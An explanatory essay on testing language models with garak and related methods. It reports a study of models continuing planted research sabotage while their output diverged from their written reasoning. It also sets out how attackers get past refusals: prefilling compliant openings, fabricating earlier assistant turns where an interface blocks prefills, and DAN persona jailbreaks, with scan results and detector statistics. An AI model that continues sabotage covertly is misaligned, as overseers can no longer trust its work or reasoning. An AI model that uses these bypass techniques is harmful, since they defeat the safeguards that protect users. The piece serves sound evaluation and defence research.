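The ContinueSlursReclaimedSlurs probe's list includes reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or friendship. The detector scores both friendly and hostile uses as failures because the spelling is the same.

Evidence from content moderation suggests that replacing the detector with a language model that reads the whole reply would be difficult. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community members, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and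 derogatory use to the prompt, where a system allowed it, changed the system's explanations more than its decisions.

The comparison is a little unfair to some of the systems. Llama Guard 3 can only mark a text as safe or unsafe and name a category of harm. Chance and Chang counted every unsafe verdict as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, so a post flagged for sexual content would count as a misreading of the slur. The human judges were also told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which is often unclear from the text alone.

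Written policies also differ on reclaimed slurs. Google's ShieldGemma lists racial slurs as prohibited content but permits positive references to a protected group, which leaves a proud use of a slur unresolved. Llama Guard's hate category covers content that demeans or dehumanises people, and Chance and Chang argue that the category, read faithfully, would not cover reclaimed use. A tester who chose one of these systems as a detector would therefore also be choosing how to treat reclaimed slurs.

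Reclamation depends on who is speaking, and a model doesn't belong to the group. If it addresses a user with a reclaimed slur, the user may reasonably hear the hostile sense, which is a reason to be stricter with a model than with a person. But when someone writes a memoir or song lyrics with an autocomplete feature, that person is the speaker, and software that won't complete the word stops them from using their own vocabulary. A tester therefore can't say whether a completed reclaimed slur is a failure without knowing the product.

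### Hostile replies that pass

The last row of the table above shows the opposite error, a hostile reply that passes because it avoids the trigger. Such a reply can even contain a slur. The prompt stops before the slur in the original sentence, so the target may complete it with a different one for the same group, which the detector will miss. The detector may also miss the original slur if an asterisk replaces a vowel.

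Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in all their keyword detectors. They compare the detectors to virus scanners that look for the signature of a known program, which catch that program but do not generalise to new ones.

Both errors can occur in one scan, so the true number of failures may be higher or lower than the number of hits. For example, a hypothetical scan might report 10 hits in 256 replies. If 6 of the hits only report or discuss a slur, and 8 of the passes are abusive but use different words, the target produced 12 abusive replies and the detector found 4 of them. The reported rate of 3.9% is close to the true rate of 4.7%, but a developer who reviewed only the hits would read mostly harmless replies and miss two thirds of the abusive ones.

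Testers can add a second detector, since garak's settings let them override a probe's recommended one. A toxicity classifier would catch some abuse that contains no listed term. It might also flag the "Pocahontas" reply, which contains words such as "racist" and "offensive", so agreement between the two detectors wouldn't prove that a reply is hostile. The set is small enough that a person can read every reply in the main report, including the passes.

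### When a chat model answers the fragment

If a chat model refuses or asks what the user meant instead of continuing the sentence, its reply passes unless it contains the term. An empty reply should also pass.

The hit rate therefore depends on two things, which can vary separately:

P(hit) = P(continues the text) · P(completes the term | continues the text)

Suppose one target continues 2% of the fragments and completes the slur every time it does, while another continues half of them but completes the slur in only 4% of those cases. If we ignore replies that mention the term while answering the user, both have a hit rate of 2%. The first has learned to answer messages but shows no evident resistance to the slur once it starts to continue a text, whereas the second usually ends the sentence another way.

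A tester could check whether the target avoids slurs or just doesn't continue fragments by adding harmless fragments cut in the same way, such as a sentence about a holiday that stops halfway through "Barcelona". If the target finishes these but not the slurs, its passes are evidence that it avoids slurs. If it responds to both by asking for the rest of the message, its passes show mainly that it doesn't continue fragments. garak's page on the continuation probes lists only the two slur sets, with no harmless version.

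Another option is to ask for a continuation. *Predict the Next Word* (2024), which compared human and machine guesses, had to do this with ChatGPT because it is a conversational model. The study first asked for one plausible next word, 40 times per context, and got very little variation, so it also asked for 40 words in a single reply. If chat models vary as little when given part of a slur, sending the same fragment ten times will add much less information than sending ten different fragments.

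An instruction changes the test, however, because a target that refuses to complete a slur may be responding to the request, whereas the original probe looks for slurs that appear without one. garak also lets the tester set a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Someone building a writing tool can use the tool's real system prompt to test whether the target completes slurs in that role. If the target passes by asking the user to finish the sentence, the result is relevant to a customer service chatbot, because a customer would see the same reply. It is much weaker evidence about a model that will work as autocomplete, where every input is an unfinished sentence and the model can't ask the user to finish it.

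## Continuing a reply or transcript that has already gone wrong

garak's slur probe leaves a sentence unfinished in the user's message, so a chat model can pass by answering the message instead of completing it. Other continuation tests close this way out by making the unfinished text look like the target's own. In a *prefill test*, this text is only the opening of a reply. In a *transcript continuation test*, the tester supplies a longer record, such as several turns of conversation or a series of actions on a computer, in which the target appears to have misbehaved already. The test is whether it keeps going.

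Prefill tests and transcript continuation tests address different risks. Prefill tests simulate an attacker who controls the software around the model and can write the start of its replies. Transcript continuation tests cover the case where a model has already gone wrong partway through a long task, perhaps with nobody watching, and has to choose its next step.

### Why an opening can get past a refusal

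Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and 96.1% of the replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens, and that once a harmful reply has started, the rest of it is about as likely as it was before the training. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

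If x is the request and h₁…hₙ is a harmful reply, then

P(h₁…hₙ | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂…hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can make a direct request very unlikely to succeed just by making the model less likely to start a compliant reply, even if the model is no less likely to finish one it has started. Suppose a model starts a compliant reply once in a thousand tries and finishes 80% of the compliant replies it starts. A direct request then succeeds 0.08% of the time. If a tester writes the first token of a compliant reply for the model, the request succeeds 80% of the time.

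Qi and colleagues also tested whether a model without safety training would refuse harmful requests if its reply began with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A base model's training text contains enough refusals for it to learn how to continue them, so safety training can get most of its effect by teaching the model to start one. The researchers also fed harmful answers to chat models and their base versions and compared each pair's predictions at each token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

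Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to stop a harmful reply it has already started. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

The researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI request, then prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the first 5 to 40 tokens of that answer. GPT-4 judged the results. Without a prefill, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with almost none of the requests.

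| Length of the prefill | Attack success rate | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Most of the rise comes from the first five tokens, as the theory predicts. The longer prefills are harder to interpret because 40 tokens of a harmful answer already contain some of the harmful content.

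The last column shows the effect of a repair in which Qi and colleagues trained the model further on 256 artificial examples of a reply that begins harmfully, breaks off and turns into a refusal. The harmful part was up to 100 tokens long in half of the training cases and absent in the rest. The model's general usefulness barely changed. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

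The low rates in the last column are partly due to the training closely resembling the test. A different kind of attack, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, still succeeded on 18.4% of HEx-PHI requests after the repair, down from 36.5%. A good result on prefills is therefore some evidence of resistance to other attacks, but it overstates the improvement.

Shallow alignment also matters to testers who never use a prefill. When the researchers only varied the random sampling settings and sampled repeatedly, the unrepaired model produced harmful replies to 54.9% of the requests. This happens because a reply can by chance start with something other than the usual refusal, and the model then continues from that opening.

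Later work has tried to extend the effect of safety training further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the suppression was 2.7 times that of standard preference training, and the models also resisted prefills better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states distinguish harmful from harmless text more clearly as a harmful reply grows longer. But this signal is strong mainly when researchers insert the marker that opens the model's turn partway through the reply and read the signal there. It is weak in the tokens of the reply itself. This suggests that a model can have information that its reply is harmful without using it to choose the next word.

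### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

Qi and colleagues describe the model's output probabilities. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, examined the internal workings of two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared two identically worded versions of each harmful request, one entirely in the user's message and one with the last few words placed at the start of the model's reply.

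Llama 2 complied with none of the requests when everything was in the user's message. With the prefill, it complied with 16% of the requests in the AdvBench dataset, about a quarter of those in JailbreakBench (26% in the paper's text, 24% in its tables) and 58% of those in MaliciousInstruct. Qwen2.5 complied with some requests even without the prefill. Adding the prefill raised its compliance rate by more than 30 percentage points on several datasets, to 68% on MaliciousInstruct.

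To find the cause, Deng and colleagues examined the models' *attention heads*. A language model of this type consists of layers, and each layer contains a number of these heads, small units that each pull in information from earlier tokens and pass it on. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

- They copied the output of a single head from one version of a request into a run on the other version, and measured how far this changed the predicted next token. Most heads hardly mattered. In Llama 2, the influential ones sat mostly in layers 15–17 and 25–27.
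- They switched off the influential heads one at a time, with the prefill in place. If the attack then succeeded more often, they called the head a *safety head*. If it succeeded less often, they called it a *continuation head*.
- They multiplied the output of these heads by a factor of up to 5, to see whether the attack's success moved in the opposite direction.

These are the attack success rates for Llama 2 when the researchers changed three heads at once:

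| | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model with prefill | 16.0% | 24% | 58% |
| Safety heads amplified fivefold | 4.4% | 16% | 16% |
| Safety heads off | 34.0% | 38% | 75% |
| Continuation heads amplified fivefold | 64.2% | 63% | 92% |
| Continuation heads off | 11.2% | 20% | 44% |
| Random heads off | 15.6% | 23% | 58% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the prefill succeeds because the model's tendency to continue a text, which comes from its original training, competes with the tendency to refuse that safety training added. The row for random heads supports this conclusion, since switching off any three heads would not have had the same effect. But with the three continuation heads off, the attack kept at least two thirds of its success on every dataset, so most of the tendency to continue must lie elsewhere in the model. The effect may also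 be smaller on new requests, because the researchers sorted the heads by their effect on these three datasets and then measured the amplification on the same ones.

The first of the three steps uses a score that, as the paper defines it, would give one of its highest values to a head that changes nothing. This contradicts the explanation beside the formula, so either the formula or the description of the runs probably contains an error. The later steps don't depend on this score, because they measure a head's effect directly by switching the head off.

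The success rates are rough because the researchers cut every reply off after 32 tokens and scored it by fixed rules. They could see whether the model began to comply, but not whether it gave any useful help. In one printed reply to a request about deceiving someone, the model continues the prefilled sentence with a warning that this would be unethical. A rule that looks for standard refusal phrases could easily miss that warning.

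The safety heads also seem to do different jobs in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether a request was harmful, without asking it to carry the request out. With its safety heads off, Llama 2 labelled only 51.5% of the AdvBench requests as harmful, compared with 89% normally, which suggests that these heads help it recognise harm. Qwen2.5 still labelled 97.1% as harmful with its heads off, so its recognition doesn't depend on them. When the researchers amplified Qwen2.5's heads fivefold, the figure dropped to 44.6%. They think this is because the heads produce refusals, which here came out as the answer "no". But the amplification may also just have disturbed the model, so the evidence for this role is weaker than for the one in Llama 2.

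The weakness extends beyond these two models, which are old and small by 2026 standards. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried more than 20 prefill strategies on current open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The attacks worked consistently on all the major ones. Some large reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, resisted generic openings but failed against openings written specifically for each model.

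### Records of earlier misbehaviour

A transcript gives the target much more text to be consistent with than a prefill does, but a record of bad behaviour is not enough to make a model behave badly. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put examples of harmful answers into a model's context and measured how often its replies to other questions were misaligned. When the examples appeared as a log of an assistant's answers, 3.9% of replies were misaligned. Adding a request to continue in the preceding style raised the rate to 52.3%. When the same material was presented as documents, the request raised the rate from 0% to 68.0%. With harmless examples of the same length, the request produced no misaligned replies. Labelling the harmful answers as negative examples, or as somebody else's, kept the rate low.

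Two testers could report very different rates from the same record of misbehaviour because they introduced it differently. Testers who use transcript continuation need to state how they present the record, and ideally try more than one way.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic gives it transcripts containing small actions that compromise a piece of research and tests whether it actively continues them. If it does, the testers also check whether its output matches its written reasoning, because a mismatch suggests that the model is acting covertly. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers this test, and *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the reported rates.

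| Model | Continued compromising the research | Output didn't match the reasoning, among these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% | |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% |

The post doesn't say which version of Mythos Preview the 65% refers to; the table assumes the later one. If so, Mythos Preview continued with mismatched reasoning in about 4.6% of all transcripts and Opus 4.6 in about 0.15%, a ratio of roughly 30 to 1. The continuation rates alone differ much less. The post also doesn't give the number of transcripts. If there were only a few hundred, the 5% for Opus 4.6 could come from a single case.

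The absolute rates depend on the test's setting, in which the testers had already started the sabotage for the model. A rate of 7% doesn't mean that the model sabotages 7% of research projects, because outside the test it would have to start the sabotage itself.

### Does the target recognise the text as foreign?

All of these tests assume that the target treats the planted text as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They conducted the study with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper defines *prefill awareness* as a model's ability to tell text it wrote from text that somebody inserted or edited.

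Harmful text is a poor way to measure this. If a model breaks off a prefilled plan to take over the world, it may have noticed that the plan isn't its own, or it may just be refusing harmful content. Wang and colleagues therefore used questions about which nobody trains a model to refuse, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of them, and after removing duplicates the researchers had 1,527. They asked each target every question in seven wordings and kept only those on which it gave the same answer every time. Then they planted text that argued for the other answer, in three ways:

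- **Reasoning.** They wrote part of the model's reasoning and cut it off in the middle of a sentence.
- **Direct answer.** They wrote about the first 25 words of its answer, also cut off in the middle of a sentence.
- **Past turn.** They invented a complete earlier answer, followed by a message from the user asking for one final choice.

The researchers also planted text arguing for the model's usual answer, as a comparison. Of 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, eight had enough stable preferences for the study.

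The researchers measured *detection* and *resistance*. A model detects the planted text if, when asked afterwards, it says that the text was not its own. It resists if it ends up departing from the position in that text, whether or not it flags anything. In the example about games, a model that finishes a paragraph praising blockbusters and then adds that it would personally choose indie games has resisted.

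Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the prefills that opposed its preferences, depending on the kind, and never flagged unaltered text. It detected planted reasoning most often and resisted it 48.6% of the time. The researchers had to put this reasoning in the visible reply because the interface did not let them write into the hidden reasoning, and the odd format may have made it easier to detect. These figures are a rough lower limit, because Opus 4.5 had to answer the question about authorship without reasoning first. With the most favourable set-up, it detected 95% of the planted reasoning. Warning models about prefills also raised detection, but caused false alarms on unaltered text.

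Detection and resistance often came apart. These are the shares of trials in which Opus 4.5 did only one of them:

| Kind of prefill | Flagged the text but followed it | Departed from the text without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 4% | 28% |

Across all models, the correlation between detecting planted reasoning and resisting it was close to zero (0.08). Wang and colleagues found that the two depend on different cues. Detection depends mainly on style. When a different model rephrased the planted reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often but resisted it about as much as before. When the researchers imitated the target model's writing style, detection fell.

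Resistance depends mainly on whether the planted text contradicts the model's preference. In every model, the odds of resisting were between 6.5 and 32.4 times as high when it did. At those ratios, a model that resists 10% of the texts that match its preference would resist 42% to 78% of those that contradict it. Much of this difference could occur without any awareness, because a model that strongly tends to say "indie games" will often return to that answer, whoever wrote the preceding paragraph.

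### What recognition does to a test

A model that treats a transcript as foreign may behave better, or just differently, than it would after making the same mistakes itself. The measured rate mixes the two situations:

measured rate = d · c₁ + (1 − d) · c₂

Here d is the share of transcripts that the model treats as foreign, c₁ is how often it continues those, and c₂ is how often it continues the ones it takes for its own. In real use, the record of the model's earlier actions is its own, so developers want to know c₂. If a model treats half of the transcripts as foreign and never continues those, a measured rate of 7% means that c₂ is 14%, so the test understates the danger by half.

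The value of d is hard to determine in practice. Wang and colleagues also gave models transcripts of seriously misaligned actions and asked afterwards who had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of cases. If d were that high and the model always stopped when it noticed, a measured rate of 7% would be compatible with a c₂ of up to 58%.

But the 88% is probably a poor estimate of d. The researchers had no misaligned transcripts that Opus 4.5 had produced itself, so they couldn't check how many of those it would also have disowned. A model could deny having written something simply because it is bad. This concern is realistic, because in their tests on harmless programming tasks, Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Some other models, notably GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini, were more likely to claim a piece of work if it had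 succeeded.

The question also comes after the continuation, so a model that says "not me" when asked may not have taken authorship into account while it was writing. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced single turns in ordinary conversations and tested 14 models. Several could pick out the replaced turns better than chance when asked. When only asked to continue, they almost never mentioned that anything was wrong, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. A silent model may still have noticed, so this doesn't show that d is near zero.

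A model that recognizes a prefill as not its own may still continue it. In the test on games and similar preferences, Opus 4.5 flagged 28% of the prefilled direct answers and followed them anyway. A model could also continue a transcript it didn't write more readily than its own if it takes the task to be writing the next part of somebody else's story, and the test would then overstate the danger.

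Part of the problem comes from careless mistakes in test software. Inspect, the institute's own testing framework, had inserted hidden tags into messages from GPT-5.2 when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed them. Testers can look for such traces in the raw text that the target receives. Matching the target's style is more work, but the results on rephrased text suggest that it would reduce detection. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting detection and resistance separately. A developer can't tell from a single rate of "good" behaviour whether the model rejects the misconduct or only the claim that it wrote the text.

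### Which interfaces still accept a prefill

When Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024, Anthropic offered customers prefilling as a way to steer Claude's answers, but it has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. According to Anthropic's API reference, *Create a Message*, a request ending in a partial reply returns an error on models that don't support prefill. Anthropic's *migration guide* confirms this for Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. According to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from the software company Agno, the restriction applies to Claude 4.6 and all later models, including through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Much of the evidence about prefill awareness depends on Opus 4.5, which predates Claude 4.6 and which Anthropic plans to retire in January 2027.

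The one exception is that if a model refuses partway through a reply, Anthropic can issue a code that lets the customer pass the unfinished text to another model to continue. The code works once, within five minutes, and only for the same request, so it is of little use to someone who wants to write their own opening.

The restriction only stops customers from writing the start of the model's current reply. Anthropic's interface normally keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation each time, including the turns attributed to Claude. An outside tester can therefore fabricate an earlier Claude turn and run a transcript continuation test even on a model that rejects prefills, as long as the last message comes from the user.

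An interface can't block prefills on an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model decides what text it receives and can begin its reply with any words. A developer who wants such a model to withstand prefills has to train it to do so. When a model is behind an interface that blocks prefills, an attack may fail only because the interface returned an error. A scan that counts this error as a pass would record the model as resistant without having tested it.

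## The 2026 AVID scans: the same models under different probes

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) holds garak results from February and March 2026 for several chat models with public weights. Each record covers one model and one probe, so readers can compare a model's results across probes and, in some records, compare how different detectors score the same replies. AVID's *Database* lists 88 of these records for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

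The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US nonprofit, runs AVID. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar describes how the group rebuilt the database around general-purpose AI systems and added 277 reports, some of them garak scans. For now, AVID will add no new "vulnerabilities", because researchers and practitioners haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. It files garak results as "measurements", its term for evaluations with data and a metric. A stronger category, "detection", is for measurements that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical, and none of the scans below has that label. An entry is therefore not a finding that a model is unsafe, and some entries record no failure.

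### Five models on three probes

The atkgen probe uses a small attacker model to try to provoke toxic replies. The slur-continuation probe "poses a partial ethnic slur", according to garak's reference page. DanInTheWild is a set of jailbreak prompts that people shared online. DAN stands for "Do Anything Now", a persona that users tell a chat model to adopt to make it ignore its rules. DAN is text that a user pastes into a chat, not a model, though AVID describes garak's dan module as evaluating "the performance of the DAN model".

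The table gives the number of replies that passed. AVID's pages are easy to misread because the text above the column of passes refers to a count of failures.

| Target | Developer | atkgen | Slur continuation | DanInTheWild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | | 256/256 | 100/256 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | Moonshot AI | 23/25 | | 100/256 |
| LFM2-24B-A2B | Liquid AI | 24/25 | 255/256 | 79/256 |
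| rnj-1-instruct | Essential AI | 25/25 | 256/256 | 95/256 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 | Mistral | 24/25 | 256/256 | 52/256 |

AVID also lists a report for each of the two blank cells, so a blank doesn't mean that nobody ran the scan.

Every model in the table passes at least 92% of its replies on the first two probes, and none passes more than 39.1% on the third. The gap is widest for Mistral Small, which completed none of 256 slurs according to AVID (2026) but failed in 204 of 256 replies in AVID's DanInTheWild record. A company could accurately quote the first figure to present the model as safe, and a competitor could just as accurately quote the second to show that it fails about four times out of five.

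The two probes differ in the failure they test for, the prompts they use and what their detectors count. We can't tell from the table alone which difference matters most, but some of AVID's other records help because only one of the three varies in them.

### How much 25 replies can show

AVID records no toxic replies from rnj-1 in 25 on atkgen, and 256 clean replies out of 256 on the slur probe. Both scores appear as 100.0 on AVID's pages, but the smaller sample leaves more uncertainty about the failure rate. When all n replies are clean, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The bound is 1.2% for the slur probe and 11.3% for atkgen, so the atkgen score is compatible with one toxic reply in nine.

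Once there are hits, the estimate needs a lower limit too. A common choice for small samples is the *Wilson interval*. For k hits in n replies, with h = k/n and z = 1.96, its limits are

( h + z²/2n ± z · √( h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

AVID reports two hits in 25 for Kimi, an interval of 2.2% to 25.0%. Mistral Small and LFM2 each had one hit, reported in separate AVID records, for an interval of 0.7% to 19.5%. These intervals overlap too much to rank the models by the atkgen column. If Kimi and rnj-1 had the same true hit rate and produced two hits between them, both hits would come from the same model 49% of the time.

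The four models together had 4 hits in 100 replies. A model with a true hit rate of 4% would get no hits in a scan of 25 replies 36% of the time, one hit 38% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. The actual results of 0, 1, 1 and 2 hits are about what a tester would get by scanning one such model four times.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because replies within one atkgen conversation aren't independent. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they use a correction called the *design effect*:

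effective sample size = n / ( 1 + (m − 1) · ρ )

Here m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between replies in the same conversation. garak's default settings allow five conversations of five replies, which matches AVID's totals of 25. The upper bound for a clean scan then depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Upper bound after no hits in 25 |
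|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 11.3% |
| 0.2 | 13.9 | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 30.2% |
| 1 | 5 | 45.1% |

AVID's records don't give the hits per conversation, so ρ is unknown. It is probably well below 1, since one rude message does not determine how the rest of a conversation goes. By default, garak ends a conversation early when the target repeats itself, and a total of 25 means that this did not happen in any of the four scans.

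The DanInTheWild samples are large enough for some comparisons. The interval for Mistral Small's pass rate is 15.8% to 25.7%. Kimi and gpt-oss-20b have the same score in separate AVID records, and the interval for each is 33.3% to 45.2%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between Mistral Small and these two models. But two equally resistant models would differ as much as rnj-1 and LFM2 do (95 passes against 79) roughly one time in seven.

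Comparing the scans prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, because some jailbreaks are harder to resist than others. But that requires the outcome for each prompt, which AVID leaves out, and the same prompts in both scans. The total of 256 equals garak's preferred limit on prompts per probe, so each scan may have used a selection from a longer list. The records don't show whether every model received the same selection.

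### What MitigationBypass counts

In these records, DanInTheWild has a single detector, *MitigationBypass*, which searches each reply for phrases from a list of typical refusals. A reply passes if it includes one of these phrases. Otherwise it counts as a hit, whatever else it contains.

Suppose a jailbreak prompt tells the target to become a pirate who obeys no rules and then asks for the pirate's views on tax. These replies would get the following verdicts if "I'm sorry" is on the list and the other replies contain no listed phrase:

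| Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The target explains, with many oaths, how to hide income from the tax office | Hit |
| The target complains, with many oaths, that taxes are too high | Hit |
| "I'd rather stay myself, but ask me anything about tax." | Hit |
| "Arr. Arr. Arr." | Hit |
| "I'm sorry to hear about your tax bill. Here is how to hide your income." | Pass |

Only the first and last replies are plausibly harmful, and the last one passes. AVID reports 161 hits for rnj-1 on DanInTheWild, but a reader can't tell from the record how many resemble the first reply and how many resemble the second, third or fourth.

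The divergence.Repeat probe shows that harmless replies can fail in large numbers. It asks the target to repeat a string many times and checks whether the target drifts into printing unintended data. According to AVID, all 36 of Kimi's replies passed the detector written for this failure, and all 36 failed the MitigationBypass detector. Kimi apparently did what the prompt asked without apologising, which would explain both results. One argument for the harsher result is that a developer who knows such prompts can leak data might want the model to refuse them, but few users would call the replies unsafe.

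The detector can use one list for many probes because refusals resemble each other far more than harmful answers do. This avoids the work of writing a separate test for every kind of harm. The approach works best when every prompt contains a request that the target should refuse, and it works badly for persona prompts that contain no harmful request.

Changes in style can also affect the score. If a developer trains a model to decline in a warmer and less formulaic way, its pass rate may fall sharply even though it refuses exactly the same requests. Phrasing could account for part of the difference between Mistral Small's 20.3% and Kimi's 39.1%.

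### One jailbreak scored by two detectors

The probe dan.Ablation_Dan_11_0 appears, from its name, to use versions of one DAN prompt with parts removed. In AVID's records, each of its 127 replies has separate verdicts from two detectors, MitigationBypass and dan.DAN. The dan.DAN detector looks for the label that a jailbroken model puts before an answer in the DAN persona.

| Target | Passes by dan.DAN | Passes by MitigationBypass |
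|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 127/127 | 67/127 |
| rnj-1-instruct | 0/127 | 45/127 |
| LFM2-24B-A2B | 4/127 | 10/127 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 | 0/127 | 2/127 |

AVID reports either a perfect score or a 47% failure rate for gpt-oss-20b. The model never used the persona's label, but 60 of its replies contain none of the listed refusal phrases. In those replies, it may have answered in its ordinary voice, refused in other words, or given harmful answers without the label. Someone with the log could find out by reading the replies, which would take about an hour.

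In the scan of rnj-1, AVID records no passes by dan.DAN and 45 by MitigationBypass, so MitigationBypass is not always the stricter detector. Every rnj-1 reply carried the label, so those 45 must also contain a refusal phrase. DAN prompts often ask for two answers, an ordinary one and one from the persona, so a reply can refuse in its first paragraph and answer as the persona in its second. MitigationBypass would pass such a reply because of the refusal. The model may instead have adopted the persona and then refused in character.

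The two detectors also rank the models differently. AVID records 4 passes for LFM2 and none for rnj-1 under dan.DAN, but 10 for LFM2 and 45 for rnj-1 under MitigationBypass. Mistral Small did poorly under both, with 0 and 2 passes. Its two scores together are better evidence than either alone, because a model that almost always adopts the label and almost never refuses has clearly accepted the persona, though the scores don't show what it then did in that persona.

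If the prompts are variations on one text, the 127 replies carry less information than replies to 127 unrelated prompts would, because a model that has learned to recognise this jailbreak will resist most versions of it. gpt-oss-20b's perfect score under the dan.DAN detector may therefore show how it handles one old and famous prompt. On the more varied DanInTheWild set, only 39.1% of the model's replies passed, but a different detector, MitigationBypass, judged them. Under MitigationBypass, 52.8% of its replies to the DAN variations passed, so the drop from 100% to 39.1% comes partly from the change of detector and partly from the change of prompts.

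### Slurs by completion and slurs by role-play

For slurs, AVID's records come close to a controlled comparison of role-play and continuation prompts. The grandma.Slurs probe tries to extract slurs by having the target play a grandmother. A hit on one of its detectors means that the reply contained a listed slur, which is nearly the same as what a hit on the slur-continuation probe means.

| Target | Slur continuation | Role-play, slur detector | Role-play, MitigationBypass |
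|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B-A2B | 255/256 | 11/12 | 0/12 |
| rnj-1-instruct | 256/256 | 10/12 | 6/12 |

The continuation probe never elicited a slur from rnj-1, but the role-play probe elicited one in 2 of 12 replies, according to AVID. The interval for the role-play rate is wide, from 4.7% to 44.8%, but even its lower end is well above the 1.2% upper bound from the continuation probe. If the replies are independent, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A tester could not have learned much about whether rnj-1 would recite a slur in character from its resistance to finishing one.

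The evidence for LFM2 is thinner. It had one hit on each probe in the AVID records, and one hit in 12 replies is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 1.5% to 35%. The records also don't give the number of prompts, and if the 12 replies came from only two or three prompts, they would be far from independent.

The models rank in opposite order in the two role-play columns. LFM2 produced listed slurs in 1 of 12 replies and rnj-1 in 2, a difference that is not statistically significant. On MitigationBypass, rnj-1 gave a standard refusal in 6 of 12 replies and LFM2 in none. Two equal models would differ this much by chance only about 1.4% of the time. LFM2 most likely accepted the role and told mostly harmless stories. A tester who wants the model to reject the game would mark it down for this, while one who cares only about slurs would be fairly satisfied that 11 of its 12 replies contained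 none.

AVID's categories make the two probes look less alike than they are. AVID files the continuation probe under ethics and performance, with labels for group fairness, toxicity and psychological safety, but files the role-play probe under security, as a case of an "over-permissive API". A reader who browses only the ethics category would see rnj-1's perfect score on the continuation probe and miss both slurs, which are filed under security.

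### How far detector quality metrics help

Detectors also disagree widely on probes other than jailbreaks. On a probe that hides an instruction inside a text, the toxicity detector named in the atkgen records passed all 256 of Mistral Small's replies, while a detector that looks for trigger words passed 164, according to AVID. These detectors look for different things, so they may both be right. But on a probe of false claims, which the target should reject, AVID records that two detectors with nearly the same purpose passed 123 and 55 of the same 150 replies. Their failure rates are 18% and 63%, so at least one of them must be wrong about many replies.

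garak's detector quality metrics, precision and recall, are meant for this situation. In principle a tester can use them to correct a score. Let r be the recall, f the share of acceptable replies that the detector wrongly flags, and t the true failure rate. The measured hit rate is then

h = r · t + f · (1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = ( h − f ) / ( r − f )

If the classifier catches 60% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, Kimi's 8% hit rate on atkgen gives an estimated true rate of (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or 10.3%. With the same error rates, rnj-1's upper bound of 11.3% for hits becomes 16% for toxic replies, because the classifier misses some of them.

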